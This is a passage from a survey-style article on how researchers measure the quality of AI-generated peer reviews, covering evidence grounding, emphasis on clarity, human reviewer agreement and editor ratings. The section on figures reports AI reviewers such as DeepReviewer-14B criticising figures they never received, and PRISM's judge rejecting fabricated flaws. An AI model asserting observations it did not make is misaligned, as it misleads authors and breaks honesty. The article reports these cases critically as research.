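| Human | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 454 | 3 |

GPT-5's reviews are more than seven times as long as human ones, and after adjusting for length, they still contain about eleven times as many references. Llama 4 Scout's reviews are four times as long as human ones but rarely cite anything.

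The counts understate how well human reviewers tie their comments to specific parts of a paper. They exclude references such as "sec 3", "line 156" and "the independence assumption", which would show the authors where to look.

A review can also cite many places in a paper and still discuss them in general terms. The same study measured how abstract the reviews were with Granuscore, on which lower scores mean finer detail. GPT-5's ICLR reviews scored 61 and the human ones 68, so GPT-5's were more detailed as well as better referenced. But Qwen3-VL's reviews scored 70, the same as Llama 4 Scout's, despite citing the paper about 28 times per review.

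The study also had GPT-5 read each paper and rate from 1 to 5 how well each review supported its judgments. Human reviews averaged 2.5 at ICLR and 3.5 at Nature Communications, and Llama 4 Scout's averaged 2.4 at both. GPT-5 gave all of its own reviews a 5. Those scores don't distinguish its better reviews from its worse ones, so this result adds little to the counts.

### Grading the evidence behind a claim

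Phan Phuoc Loc, Huynh La Viet and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, grade the evidence in a review piece by piece. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, splits each review into claims and premises, which are the statements that support a claim. A premise gets 0 if it is vague, 1 if it refers to the manuscript and 2 if it refers to outside literature. The "depth of analysis" score is then

depth = 2RS / (R + S),

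where R is the share of statements that are premises and S is the average grade of the premises divided by 2.

Suppose a review of the noisy-labels paper consists of two claims and two premises, and both premises refer to Section 3. Then R, S and the depth are all 0.5. The depth would be 0 if the premises were vague and 0.67 if they cited other papers.

This scale puts clarity comments at a disadvantage. The evidence that a paper is badly explained is nearly always in the paper itself, so even a fully supported criticism of the writing will usually get half the maximum grade, while a criticism of the paper's originality can get the maximum by citing earlier work. Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues label statements by subject, including clarity, but the labels don't affect the score.

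On 600 papers from recent machine-learning conferences, human reviews averaged 0.49 for depth. The AI reviewers CycleReviewer and DeepReview came close at 0.48, and three others scored between 0.34 and 0.40. But the ranking is fragile, since every reviewer's score rose by 0.05 to 0.17 when the researchers removed the examples of each grade from the judge's instructions.

PRISM also rates comments from 0 to 2 for specificity, meaning whether they pinpoint concrete elements such as sections or equations. CycleReviewer averaged 1.89, compared with 1.73 for people. But in CoCoReviewBench, both versions of CycleReviewer scored well below people on grounding. The most likely explanation is that grounding also requires stating what is wrong, though the two studies also used different judges and papers. A claim that an AI reviewer is "more specific than people" therefore means little unless we know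 how specificity was defined.

Unlike CoCoReviewBench, PRISM checks criticisms against the manuscript. Its judge reads the paper and rejects any alleged flaw that is fabricated, unreasonable or based on a misreading. It rejected about 16% of the flaws raised by CycleReviewer and 4% of those raised by another system, Reviewer2. Experienced reviewers who rechecked a sample from 30 papers agreed with the judge 77% of the time.

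Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues note that the true error rates are probably higher, because the judge tends not to reject generic criticisms. If a reviewer writes that Section 3 never defines τ, anyone can check the section and reject the comment if the definition is there. "The paper is hard to follow" is much more difficult to refute and will tend to pass as valid. A low rate of invalid criticism may therefore partly reflect vagueness, since errors in specific comments are easier to catch.

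### Comments on figures the models never saw

The AI reviewers in CoCoReviewBench received only text, but Deng and colleagues found that every model occasionally commented on figures. DeepReviewer-14B wrote that one paper's Figure 8 was poorly documented and that its lack of clear axis labels and scaling information made the results hard to interpret. Qwen3-32B criticized the qualitative analysis in another paper's figures for lacking diverse examples. Gemini-3-Pro wrote that a caption's mention of a z-axis might be inconsistent with two-dimensional plots.

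Gemini-3-Pro couldn't look at the plots, but it could have read about the z-axis in the captions, which would have given it some grounds to suspect a contradiction. DeepReviewer-14B had no such grounds for its comment, because a paper's text doesn't normally reveal whether a figure's axes have labels.

DeepReviewer-14B's comment would probably get a 5 for grounding, since it names the figure and identifies what is missing. It also explains why this matters, which should earn it some credit for verifiability. A judge that sees only the comment cannot tell whether the reviewer studied the figure. The comment could even be true by luck, because missing axis labels are common. Deng and colleagues suspect that models learn such remarks from human reviews in their training data.

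Comments on unseen figures are rare, but they are useful evidence because the researchers know that the models didn't receive the figures, so any comment on how a figure looks has no basis. Comments on the text are harder to judge. When an AI reviewer calls Section 3 confusing, it may have found a real problem or only repeated something that reviewers often write, and the authors have to reread the section to find out which.

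## How often AI reviewers raise problems of clarity

CoCoReviewBench doesn't penalise an AI reviewer for leaving out a subject. A reviewer that criticised the writing of only one paper in a hundred could therefore score well on clarity if its criticisms were perceptive, while one that criticised the writing of every paper could score poorly if it was usually wrong.

Researchers measure how often a reviewer raises clarity by emphasis, the share of the reviewer's comments that goes to each subject. Suppose the human reviewers of the noisy-labels paper make ten criticisms in total, three of them about clarity, and an AI reviewer makes twenty, also with three about clarity. The emphasis on clarity is 30% for the humans and 15% for the AI reviewer, which is 15 percentage points lower, or 50% lower in relative terms. Some studies report percentage points and others relative differences, so their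 results can look more or less similar than they are.

In this example, the authors get three clarity comments from each side. A negative gap means that clarity takes up a smaller share of the review, but the authors may still hear just as much about it. The gap also doesn't show who was right, because mistaken and sound complaints count equally toward emphasis.

### Twelve models and 898 papers

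In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models review 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Each model listed three to five strengths and three to five weaknesses, and tagged each point as novelty, technical quality, significance, clarity, reproducibility or something else. The researchers sorted the human reviewers' points into the same six categories. For each category, they then subtracted the human share of points from each model's share.

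Nearly all the models gave clarity a smaller share of their criticisms than people did. The seven largest gaps that Li and colleagues report in their text are these:

| Model | Date of version | Gap on clarity, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | −20.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | −19.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −17.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | March 2026 | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | −15.0 |
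| Gemini-3-Flash | December 2025 | −14.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | June 2025 | −13.7 |

A share can't fall below zero, so a shortfall of 20.4 points means that people devoted at least 20.4% of their criticisms to clarity. GPT-5.4's overall mix of subjects was among the most human-like, but its share for clarity was still 15 points lower than people's. Several models devoted a larger share of their criticisms to reproducibility than people did, including GPT-4.1-mini (+13.1 points), Llama-3.3-70B (+11.2) and GPT-5-mini (+10.0).

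Li and colleagues' clarity category is broader than paper clarity as defined here. It includes the adequacy of related work as well as writing, logical flow and figures, so a complaint about missing citations can count as a clarity comment. They also report gaps for these parts. All 12 models criticised the quality of the writing less than people did, by 5.3 to 11.8 points, and most criticised the logical flow less, by about 4 to 5 points. Related work therefore can't explain the whole gap. Writing alone seems to account for about two-thirds of GPT-5.4-mini's gap, but well under half of Gemini-3-Flash's.

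However, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-9B each named the writing as a strength more often than people did, by about 5 points. GPT-5.4-mini praised it less often than people did, by 7 points, and also criticised it less often.

The instructions may have widened the gap by limiting each model to five weaknesses. Human reviewers can list every small fault they notice in the writing, but a model with a full list would have to drop a complaint about, say, the experiments to mention an undefined symbol. Most reviewers under that limit would leave out the symbol. Li and colleagues gave all the models the same limit, so their results don't show how much it mattered.

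### Whether the same papers attract the criticism

An AI reviewer can raise clarity problems as often overall as human reviewers do and still criticise the wrong papers. *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models* (Shin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared reviews paper by paper. The eight models it tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still in use.

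The researchers used 676 rejected submissions to ICLR from 2021 to 2024. They left out accepted papers because OpenReview shows the version revised after review. For each submission, GPT-4o extracted the strengths and weaknesses from the meta-review and filled in details from the individual reviews. Another model, o3-mini, then labelled every point from the human and AI reviews by the aspect it concerned, such as validity, clarity, novelty or impact. Its aspect labels agreed well with the researchers' own (reliability 0.86).

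Three scores describe how well the labels match. For criticism of clarity, they are:

- **Precision:** of the papers whose clarity the AI reviewer criticised, the share whose clarity the human experts criticised too.
- **Recall:** of the papers whose clarity the experts criticised, the share whose clarity the AI reviewer criticised too.
- **F1:** a combination of precision P and recall R, equal to 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either of them is low.

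GPT-4o had a precision of 0.406, a recall of 0.754 and an F1 of 0.528 when identifying papers whose clarity the experts criticised. These scores imply that it criticised clarity in almost twice as many papers as the experts did, so it does not seem to have neglected clarity problems. If the experts had criticised the clarity of 40 papers out of 100, for example, GPT-4o would have criticised 30 of those 40 and 44 others. It did much worse on praise, naming clarity as a strength in only 22% of the papers where the experts had done so, with an F1 of 0.202.

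For criticism of validity, which covers soundness, completeness and rigour, GPT-4o's F1 was 0.945. All eight models had a precision of about 0.91 and a recall of at least 0.985, probably because the experts found some fault with the validity of about nine papers in ten and the models found one in practically all of them. An AI reviewer that made the same complaint about validity in every review would have scored about as well. Most of the gap between 0.945 for validity and 0.528 for clarity therefore reflects how common each criticism is rather than better judgment of validity.

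The differences between models are more informative:

| Criticism of clarity | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.406 | 0.754 | 0.528 |
| o1 | 0.406 | 0.527 | 0.459 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.450 | 0.359 | 0.399 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.454 | 0.302 | 0.362 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.410 | 0.183 | 0.253 |

DeepSeek-V3 criticised clarity in less than half as many papers as the experts and far fewer than GPT-4o, yet its precision was practically the same as GPT-4o's. If DeepSeek-V3 had criticised only the worst-written papers, it should have agreed with the experts more often than a reviewer that criticised most papers.

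Some of the apparent errors may come from using meta-reviews as the reference. A meta-review concentrates on what decided the outcome, so it may omit a reviewer's justified complaint about notation, and an AI reviewer that made the same complaint would lose precision. But the scores are also too generous, because Shin and colleagues compared only the labels. If the experts found a proof hard to follow and GPT-4o criticized the figure captions, the two would count as agreeing.

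Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, used the same labels and collection of expert reviews to assess newer models. They compared the share of comments that each model and the human reviewers gave to each subject, and summarised the difference as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they differ more. For the aspects that reviewers criticised, the divergence was 0.090 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.091 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.190 for GPT-5 mini and 0.491 for GPT-5.1. It was 0.441 for GPT-4o mini, a much older model, so newer models are not reliably closer to human reviewers.

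A single divergence combines all the aspects, so it can't show how much of the difference is due to clarity. Teo and colleagues compare the aspects separately for a few reviewers, including their own system, Multi-Layered Review, which uses Claude Sonnet 4 to read a paper in three passes before writing the review. Human reviewers gave more of their criticism to clarity and novelty than the system did, and less to validity. In their praise, too, they stressed clarity, while the system stressed validity. Teo and colleagues mention that GPT-5.1 favors validity over novelty, so its large divergence may have little to do with clarity.

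### Reviews from a real conference

In all these experiments, researchers wrote the instructions for the model, but Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, studied reviews that people had submitted to ICLR 2026 as their own. Pangram, a program that classifies text as human or machine-written, had flagged about 21% of the conference's 75,000 reviews as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues selected about 9,000 papers that each had one review classified as entirely human-written and one as entirely AI-written, for a total of about 18,000 reviews. They then had GPT-4o label each review with up to three main strengths and three main weaknesses it raised about the paper, chosen from a fixed list.

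About 17% of human reviews and 12% of AI-written ones listed clarity among the main strengths, so the AI-written reviews were 32% less likely to do so. (The paper's main text reports that humans were 32% more likely, but the figures in its table make them 48% more likely.) The difference was larger for criticism. About 14% of human reviews and 6% of AI-written ones listed clarity among the main weaknesses, which makes the AI-written reviews 58% less likely to do so. They were also 66% less likely to list weaknesses in writing and presentation, which was a separate category.

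Both reviews in a pair concern the same paper, so differences in paper quality can't explain these results. The limit of three weaknesses might explain some of them. AI reviews are usually longer, and the more problems a review lists, the less likely it is that a complaint about the writing will be among the top three. AI reviews could therefore mention unclear notation as often as human reviews do, but have it counted less often.

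Abdulhai and colleagues also acknowledge that Pangram's errors could introduce correlations. For instance, a hurried list of typos looks human, so the classifier may be slightly more likely to label a review as human if it complains about the writing. Nobody knows which models the reviewers used or what they asked for. A reviewer who told a model to concentrate on the experiments would get a review with little about clarity, even if the model would otherwise have commented on it.

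*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) provides contrary evidence. The researchers had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 submissions to the same conference, which had chosen a third of the papers for talks and a third for posters, and rejected the rest. The researchers converted each criticism into a numerical representation of its meaning, used an algorithm to group similar ones, and then named the 14 resulting groups, one of which was poor writing, presentation and technical clarity.

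Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez list clarity among the concerns that people and models both raised often. The differences they highlight are that models complained more about missing comparisons with baselines, the existing methods against which a new one is tested, and people complained more about computing costs. But they show each group's share only in a chart and did not test the difference for clarity, so the two groups could still differ on it by several percentage points.

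The two ICLR 2026 studies also disagree on subjects other than clarity. In Abdulhai and colleagues' data, AI-written reviews criticised computational efficiency more than human reviews did, and comparisons with other work less. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found the opposite on both subjects. Findings about which subjects AI reviewers emphasise evidently depend a good deal on the models, the instructions and how researchers group the comments.

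Two features of the 300-paper study would tend to narrow a gap on clarity between AI and human reviewers. First, its instructions followed ICLR's guidance, which asks reviewers whether the submission is clear and tells them to be as comprehensive as possible. Li and colleagues, by contrast, allowed at most five weaknesses. Second, the study treated the conference's official reviews as human, although Pangram's figure suggests that a model wrote about one in five.

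### Reviews written with some help

Many reviewers use a language model to polish or expand a review rather than to write all of it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, looked for the effects of such help in 188,198 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, the latest from ICLR 2025. They identified the assisted reviews with a statistical method that relies on reference texts by experts and by language models. A smaller language model labelled each sentence of a review with one of eight aspects, including clarity, originality and replicability, and as positive or negative.

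Their results contradict those of Li and colleagues on two subjects. After language models came into use, reviews focused more on summaries and surface-level clarity, and less on originality and replicability. These changes were larger in the model-assisted reviews.

The studies may conflict partly because they count different things. Wu, Zhang and colleagues count sentences, and their measure of emphasis includes praise. If a reviewer asks a model to turn rough notes into a full review, the model may add that the paper is well organised and easy to follow. That sentence would raise the measured emphasis on clarity without identifying a problem, and it would not affect Li and colleagues' figures for weaknesses. But praise can't explain the whole conflict, because Abdulhai and colleagues found that fully AI-written reviews also mentioned clarity as a strength less often.

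A reviewer who uses a model to help write a review has usually decided what to criticise before the model starts writing. If the reviewer has noticed that the noisy-labels paper never states its selection rule, the model only has to phrase the complaint. Clarity comments can therefore increase in assisted reviews even if the model seldom notices such problems by itself.

### Where a missing detail is counted

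The gap could also come partly from how studies label complaints. The complaint that the noisy-labels paper never explains how its scores select the training set could be labelled differently in different studies. Li and colleagues' scheme puts incomplete descriptions of a method under reproducibility, whereas Shin and colleagues' instructions to the labelling model give a method description that "is ambiguous or lacks details" as an example of a clarity problem. CoCoReviewBench might put the complaint under either quality or clarity. If AI reviewers tend to write "the paper omits details needed for replication" where people write "I couldn't follow Section 3", a study could record a difference in emphasis even though both noticed the same omission.

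This might help explain why GPT-4o seemed ready to criticise clarity in Shin and colleagues' study, while the newer models in Li and colleagues' study seemed reluctant. Complaints about missing details would have counted towards clarity in the first study and reproducibility in the second. The studies also used different models and units of comparison, so the labels are only one possible reason.

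A rough test is to count every comment that Li and colleagues labelled as reproducibility, whether from a person or a model, as a comment about clarity. The combined gap is then −10.4 points for GPT-5-mini and −10.9 for Qwen3-235B, so even this extreme relabelling removes only about half of the clarity gap.

A realistic relabelling would remove much less of the gap, because most of the extra reproducibility comments weren't about how well the paper was explained. Complaints about unreleased code or data account for about 9.7 points of GPT-5-mini's 10.0-point excess on reproducibility. Moving only the other reproducibility comments to clarity barely changes GPT-5-mini's gap, which is then about −20 points. Qwen3-235B's gap grows to about −22, because it made those comments less often than people did.

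A similar check on the ICLR 2026 reviews gives the same result. GPT-4o labelled both the human and the AI-written reviews, so the result doesn't depend on how models tag their own comments. Clarity, writing and reproducibility together filled 9.6% of the available places for weaknesses in the human reviews and 5.1% in the AI-written ones. Reproducibility's share was higher in the AI-written reviews by less than one percentage point, far too little to offset the drop in clarity and writing.

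Neither test covers complaints classified under technical quality. Li and colleagues' scheme associates unstated assumptions and missing technical details with the soundness of theoretical claims, so a model might well tag the missing selection rule as a technical problem. The gap is therefore better established for complaints about writing and organisation than for complaints that a paper explains too little. To measure the gap in complaints about missing explanations, researchers would need a separate category for them and someone to apply it without knowing whether a person or a model wrote each comment.

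## How far human reviewers agree about clarity

When studies score AI reviewers by their agreement with human reviewers, disagreement among the humans limits how high the AI can score. Suppose two people each judge whether 100 papers are clear, and they agree on 70. A model can match both reviewers on those 70 papers. On each of the other 30, any verdict matches one reviewer and contradicts the other, so no model can average more than 85% agreement with the two.

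A model that doesn't read the papers can still agree with reviewers more closely than they agree with each other. Suppose three reviewers give a paper 2, 3 and 4 for clarity. Compared with the average of the other two, their scores are off by 1.5, 0 and 1.5 points, or 1 point on average. A model that gives every paper a 3 is off by a third of a point on average when compared with the same three averages.

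This may partly explain a result in *Style over Substance?* (2026), which compared overall scores for 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with the average of the human reviewers was 0.882, compared with 0.835 for a held-out human, 0.811 for GPT-5.5 and 0.791 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. But Claude's scores also predicted acceptance decisions moderately well, so it wasn't simply giving middling scores.

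### What reviewers write about clarity

Deng and colleagues surveyed the human reviews in CoCoReviewBench and found that 80.16% of them mention clarity, more than mention originality (71%) or significance (48%). Most of these reviews discuss the writing. Only 27% of all reviews comment on notation and 23% on figures, so when one reviewer complains about an undefined symbol, another will often not mention it, even if both noticed it.

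To see how these comments relate to reviewers' overall scores, Deng and colleagues had GPT-5-Mini read each reviewer's comments on a subject and infer a score from 1 to 4. The inferred clarity score has a correlation of 0.34 with the overall score, compared with 0.48 for quality, 0.45 for originality and 0.32 for significance. Within clarity, the correlation is 0.37 for writing and about 0.25 each for notation and figures. The reviewers didn't give these scores themselves, so GPT-5-Mini's misreadings may have weakened the correlations.

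Writing is also among the three subcategories with the most conflicts between reviewers, along with the novelty of the method and the design of the experiments. Deng and colleagues counted the papers in which one reviewer contradicted another and the meta-review showed one of them to be wrong. This count probably exaggerates how contentious writing is, because conflicts are more likely on subjects that reviewers discuss often, and writing is the second most discussed of the 23 subcategories. The conflicts over novelty of method are more striking, because fewer than half of the reviews discuss it.

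### Agreement on scores

Scores are easier to compare than comments because every reviewer has to give them. Agreement on the overall rating is low. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.18 between two reviewers' ratings of the same paper across all of ICLR 2026. In the ICLR data used by *DeepInstructor* (2026), 34% of reviewer pairs gave a paper the same rating and 20% gave ratings at least four points apart.

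Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, measured agreement on ratings with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha among human reviewers was 0.34 at ICLR and 0.24 at NeurIPS. Between GPT-5 and human reviewers it was 0.36 and 0.26, so GPT-5 agreed with people on ratings about as well as they agreed with each other.

Separate figures for clarity are much rarer. At the 2016 NeurIPS conference (then called NIPS), reviewers scored clarity, quality, novelty and impact from 1 to 5. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017) compared pairs of reviewers who had scored the same two papers, checking whether both preferred the same one. On every criterion, reviewers gave two papers the same score more than 30% of the time. Excluding ties left 572 comparisons for clarity.

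The study leaves open whether reviewers agree less about clarity than about quality, because it shows the rates of disagreement only in a chart and does not test whether clarity differs from the other criteria. Its statistical tests compare invited reviewers with volunteers. There was no significant difference in consistency between the two groups, though the volunteers supplied only 42 of the comparisons for clarity.

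ICLR reviewers score soundness, presentation and contribution separately, which should allow a more recent comparison. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) reports intraclass correlations, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between papers rather than between reviewers of the same paper. For 2025 it gives 0.166 for soundness and 0.186 for contribution, but no figure for presentation. Reviewers for the 2023 Conference on Cognitive Computational Neuroscience also scored impact and clarity separately. *Paper scoring through individual reviewer quality estimates for Open Peer Review* (Zahorodnii, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.16 between reviewers for impact, but gives no figure for clarity.

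If agreement on presentation at ICLR is similar to agreement on soundness, about 0.17, it sets a low ceiling for any AI reviewer. A model that knew exactly what reviewers would think of each paper on average would still have a correlation of only √0.17, or 0.41, with the scores of one reviewer. Averaging the scores of k reviewers helps, because the reliability of the average is

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

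where r is the agreement between two reviewers. For three reviewers this gives 0.38, which raises the ceiling to 0.62. It would take about 20 reviewers per paper to bring the reliability to 0.8. An AI reviewer with a correlation of 0.3 with one person's presentation scores might therefore look poor, while in fact predicting them better than a second person would.

### Readability and argument

In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) collected published measurements of how far people agree about many qualities of writing. A language-model agent searched for the studies, and a second pass checked the figures against the original papers. The measurements closest to paper clarity come from Phani and colleagues (2014), Cachola and colleagues (2025) and Korobeynikova and colleagues (2026). Figures for broader judgments come from Wachsmuth and colleagues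 (2017) on arguments, Cohen and Patel (2005) on abstracts, and Bornmann and colleagues (2010) on manuscripts.

| What people judged | Raters and material | Agreement | Original study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified German texts | 3 experts, 360 pairs of texts | α = 0.75 | Korobeynikova and colleagues |
| Readability of scientific summaries, in two classes | not stated | κ = 0.6 | Cachola and colleagues |
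| Readability of passages | 7 raters, 30 passages | median κ = 0.50 | Phani and colleagues |
| Abstracts | 11 reviewers, 87 abstracts | κ = 0.21 and 0.39 | Cohen and Patel |
| Argument quality | 7 raters | α at most 0.22 | Wachsmuth and colleagues |
| Whole manuscripts | 48 studies | mean κ = 0.17 | Bornmann and colleagues |

The studies used different scales and formulas, so small differences between the rows mean little. But people seem to agree moderately well on whether a text is easy to read and much less on whether an argument or a whole manuscript is good.

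Judging a paper's clarity involves both kinds of judgment. Most readers of the noisy-labels paper would agree that the version in poor English reads badly. They would find it harder to agree on whether the polished version explains enough, because a reader has to follow the method closely to notice that the selection rule is missing. Reviewers therefore probably agree more about wording than about whether a paper explains enough. None of the studies in the table tested this, and Spangher and colleagues caution that many of their matches between a quality and a published study are loose.

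### How presentation affects the verdict

Bichler and Gopal also estimated how much presentation counts towards a reviewer's overall rating, using 150,634 reviews from ICLR 2024 to 2026. For reviewer j of paper i, their model is

overall rating = αᵢ + β₁ · soundness + β₂ · presentation + β₃ · contribution + β₄ · confidence + error.

The term αᵢ absorbs everything the reviewers of a paper have in common, including the paper's actual quality, so the coefficients depend only on differences between reviewers of the same paper. Each coefficient is how many standard deviations higher the overall rating is when a reviewer scores that criterion one point higher and the other scores stay the same.

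| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 0.322 | 0.319 | 0.390 |
| Presentation | 0.195 | 0.204 | 0.244 |
| Contribution | 0.524 | 0.493 | 0.605 |
| Presentation as a share of contribution | 37% | 41% | 40% |

Presentation has the smallest coefficient of the three criteria every year, but it isn't negligible. In a separate analysis of acceptance decisions, its coefficient was 33% to 39% as large as contribution's. The ranking is consistent with *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025), which found that the overall rating correlates most strongly with contribution, followed by soundness.

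Small changes in ratings can matter because many papers are close to the acceptance threshold. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) modelled ICLR 2026 as accepting the papers with the highest average ratings. In that model, changing one randomly chosen reviewer's rating by one level would have flipped the decision for about 30% of submissions. A one-point difference in the presentation score is associated with a rating change of less than one level, so disagreement about presentation alone would flip far fewer decisions.

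These are associations, and the influence could run the other way. A reviewer who likes the main idea may also rate the writing generously, which would give presentation a positive coefficient even if it had no effect on the verdict.

An experiment by Feld and colleagues (2024) provides better evidence that editing a paper's language changes how reviewers judge it. As Bichler and Gopal describe it, economists rated language-edited versions of working papers higher than the unedited versions and were more willing to recommend them for a conference. But Bichler and Gopal point out that the editing may also have made the papers' contributions easier to assess. Understanding a good method better is a sound reason to give a higher score, so the economists weren't necessarily rewarding polish for its own sake.

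### Random disagreement or different readers

Human reviewers disagree about clarity, so a single comparison, such as one AI comment that contradicts one human comment, is weak evidence that AI reviewers are worse. An average over more than a thousand papers is stronger evidence. Random disagreement lowers the held-out human reviewer's marks as well as the AI's, so it is more likely to hide a gap between them than to create one.

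The disagreement may also reflect real differences between readers. Suppose one reviewer of the noisy-labels paper works on crowdsourced labels and assumes that the authors keep each example with probability s. Another works on image recognition and can't tell how the authors chose the training set. The first reviewer calls Section 3 clear and the second calls it confusing, but both accurately describe their own experience of reading it.

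CoCoReviewBench handles disagreements about clarity poorly, because its filter discards whichever opinion the meta-review contradicts. This makes sense for a dispute about whether a proof is valid, where the two sides can't both be right, but a section can be clear to one reader and confusing to another. If the meta-review called the section clear, an AI reviewer that warned it could confuse some readers would lose marks for correctness.

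This probably affects only a small part of the benchmark. Deng and colleagues found opinions that lost out in disputes between reviewers in 22% of papers and 8% of reviews, and those figures cover all subjects. More often, the reviewers probably didn't include the reader who would have got stuck.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers' backgrounds affect their ratings. At ICLR 2023, Zahorodnii and colleagues found that overall ratings had a correlation of 0.24 between reviewers who reported low confidence (2 out of 5) and 0.49 between those who reported the highest confidence. Expertise could explain the difference, though unsure reviewers may also have read less carefully. At NIPS 2016, clarity was the only criterion on which invited and volunteer reviewers gave significantly different average scores, but the difference was less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

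Reviewers can agree more after discussion without judging papers more accurately. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, found that the correlation between two reviewers' overall ratings at ICLR 2025 rose from 0.15 before the authors' replies and the discussion to 0.33 afterwards. When they simulated similar score changes without giving reviewers new information about the papers, the correlation rose to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that belonged among the best 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real discussions do bring new information, so they may improve decisions, but higher agreement alone doesn't show that they do.

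Researchers could separate random disagreement from real differences between readers by giving the same paper to many readers whose backgrounds they know, and asking some of them to judge it again later. If readers changed their own judgments, that would suggest some of the disagreement is random. If specialists consistently found a section clear and readers from neighbouring fields consistently didn't, the difference would be real. A good reviewer should then say which readers are likely to get stuck and where.

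Several AI reviewers may not provide that range of readers. In a sample of 60 ICLR 2026 papers, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found a correlation of 0.49 between the overall scores of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.14 between human reviewers. The sample is small and the scores aren't specifically about clarity. But if the two models agree this closely about clarity too, a second AI review will add less information than a second human review about which readers will find a paper unclear.

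## Studies in which people rate AI and human reviews

CoCoReviewBench gives little credit for a comment on clarity that no other reviewer made, even if the comment is right and useful. In other studies, editors, authors and scientists rated AI and human reviews directly. AI reviewers do much better in these ratings than on CoCoReviewBench, including on clarity.

How much we can trust a rating depends on what the rater knows. Suppose an AI reviewer complains that the noisy-labels paper never defines the symbol *a*, although the passage does define it. The paper's authors would immediately see the mistake, but an editor who had read only the reviews might well find the comment helpful.

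A person who has to rate the usefulness of a review's comments on the writing will give a low mark to a review that has none, whereas CoCoReviewBench skips any subject that the reviewer didn't mention.

### Editors at two medical journals

The result most at odds with the benchmark comes from *The BMJ*, a medical journal. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues report preliminary data on five submissions. Five models (GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash) and two people reviewed each submission. An experienced editor then scored all 35 reviews with the Review Quality Instrument, which has eight questions answered on a five-point scale. One question concerns paper clarity, since it covers how useful the reviewer's comments are on the paper's writing, organisation, tables and figures.

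On that question, the AI reviews averaged 3.72 and the human reviews 1.80. This 1.92-point gap was larger than the gaps for identifying strengths and weaknesses (4.12 against 2.70) and for constructiveness (4.00 against 3.00).

The human reviews scored very low, with a standard deviation of 0.63. If the editor gave whole-number marks from 1 to 5, the mean and standard deviation imply that the ten marks were three 1s, six 2s and one 3. In that case, the average AI review scored higher than the best human review. Such uniformly low marks suggest that the human reviewers wrote very little about the papers' writing, rather than giving bad advice about it.

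Five submissions are too few to establish much, especially with only one editor rating the reviews. The reported significance (p < 0.001) comes from a test that treats all 35 reviews as independent, although each paper has seven reviews and the same editor's taste affects every rating. Alahdab and colleagues don't say whether the editor had read the submissions or knew which reviews came from models. Their full design includes 200 submissions to four BMJ journals, a second editor rating the reviews, and a survey of the authors.

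Model progress can't explain why this result differs from the benchmark's, since all five models are older than GPT-5.2, the strongest model in CoCoReviewBench.

A study at a cardiology journal was blinded more carefully but provides less evidence about clarity. Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, collected 77 human reviews of 40 manuscripts and generated 41 more with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Two investigators put all the reviews into a common format, removing bullet points and stock phrases that might reveal that a model wrote a review. Two editors who didn't know the origin of the reviews then scored them from 0 to 2 in seven areas.

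The AI reviews scored higher than the human reviews on precision (1.90 against 1.44), which covers how specific and accurate the criticism is, and on focus, balance and suggestions for improvement. They also scored higher on conclusiveness (1.93 against 1.78), which is how clear the reviewer's overall recommendation is. Conclusiveness is an aspect of the review's clarity, but none of the seven areas covers how well the manuscript was written. Zancanaro and colleagues don't say whether the editors had read the manuscripts, which the editors would have needed to do to judge accuracy properly.

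*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) cites a study of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did.

### Claude against well-paid reviewers

Journal reviewers are usually unpaid and short of time, so a model may outperform them without being especially good. King and Worthington wanted a stronger comparison, so they used reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to read a whole draft and suggest improvements before the authors submit it to a journal. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

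The study includes 124 drafts and 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft, including its figures and tables, under two conditions. In one, it followed the same guidelines as the human reviewers and had no tools. In the other, it had a specially written prompt and could search the web.

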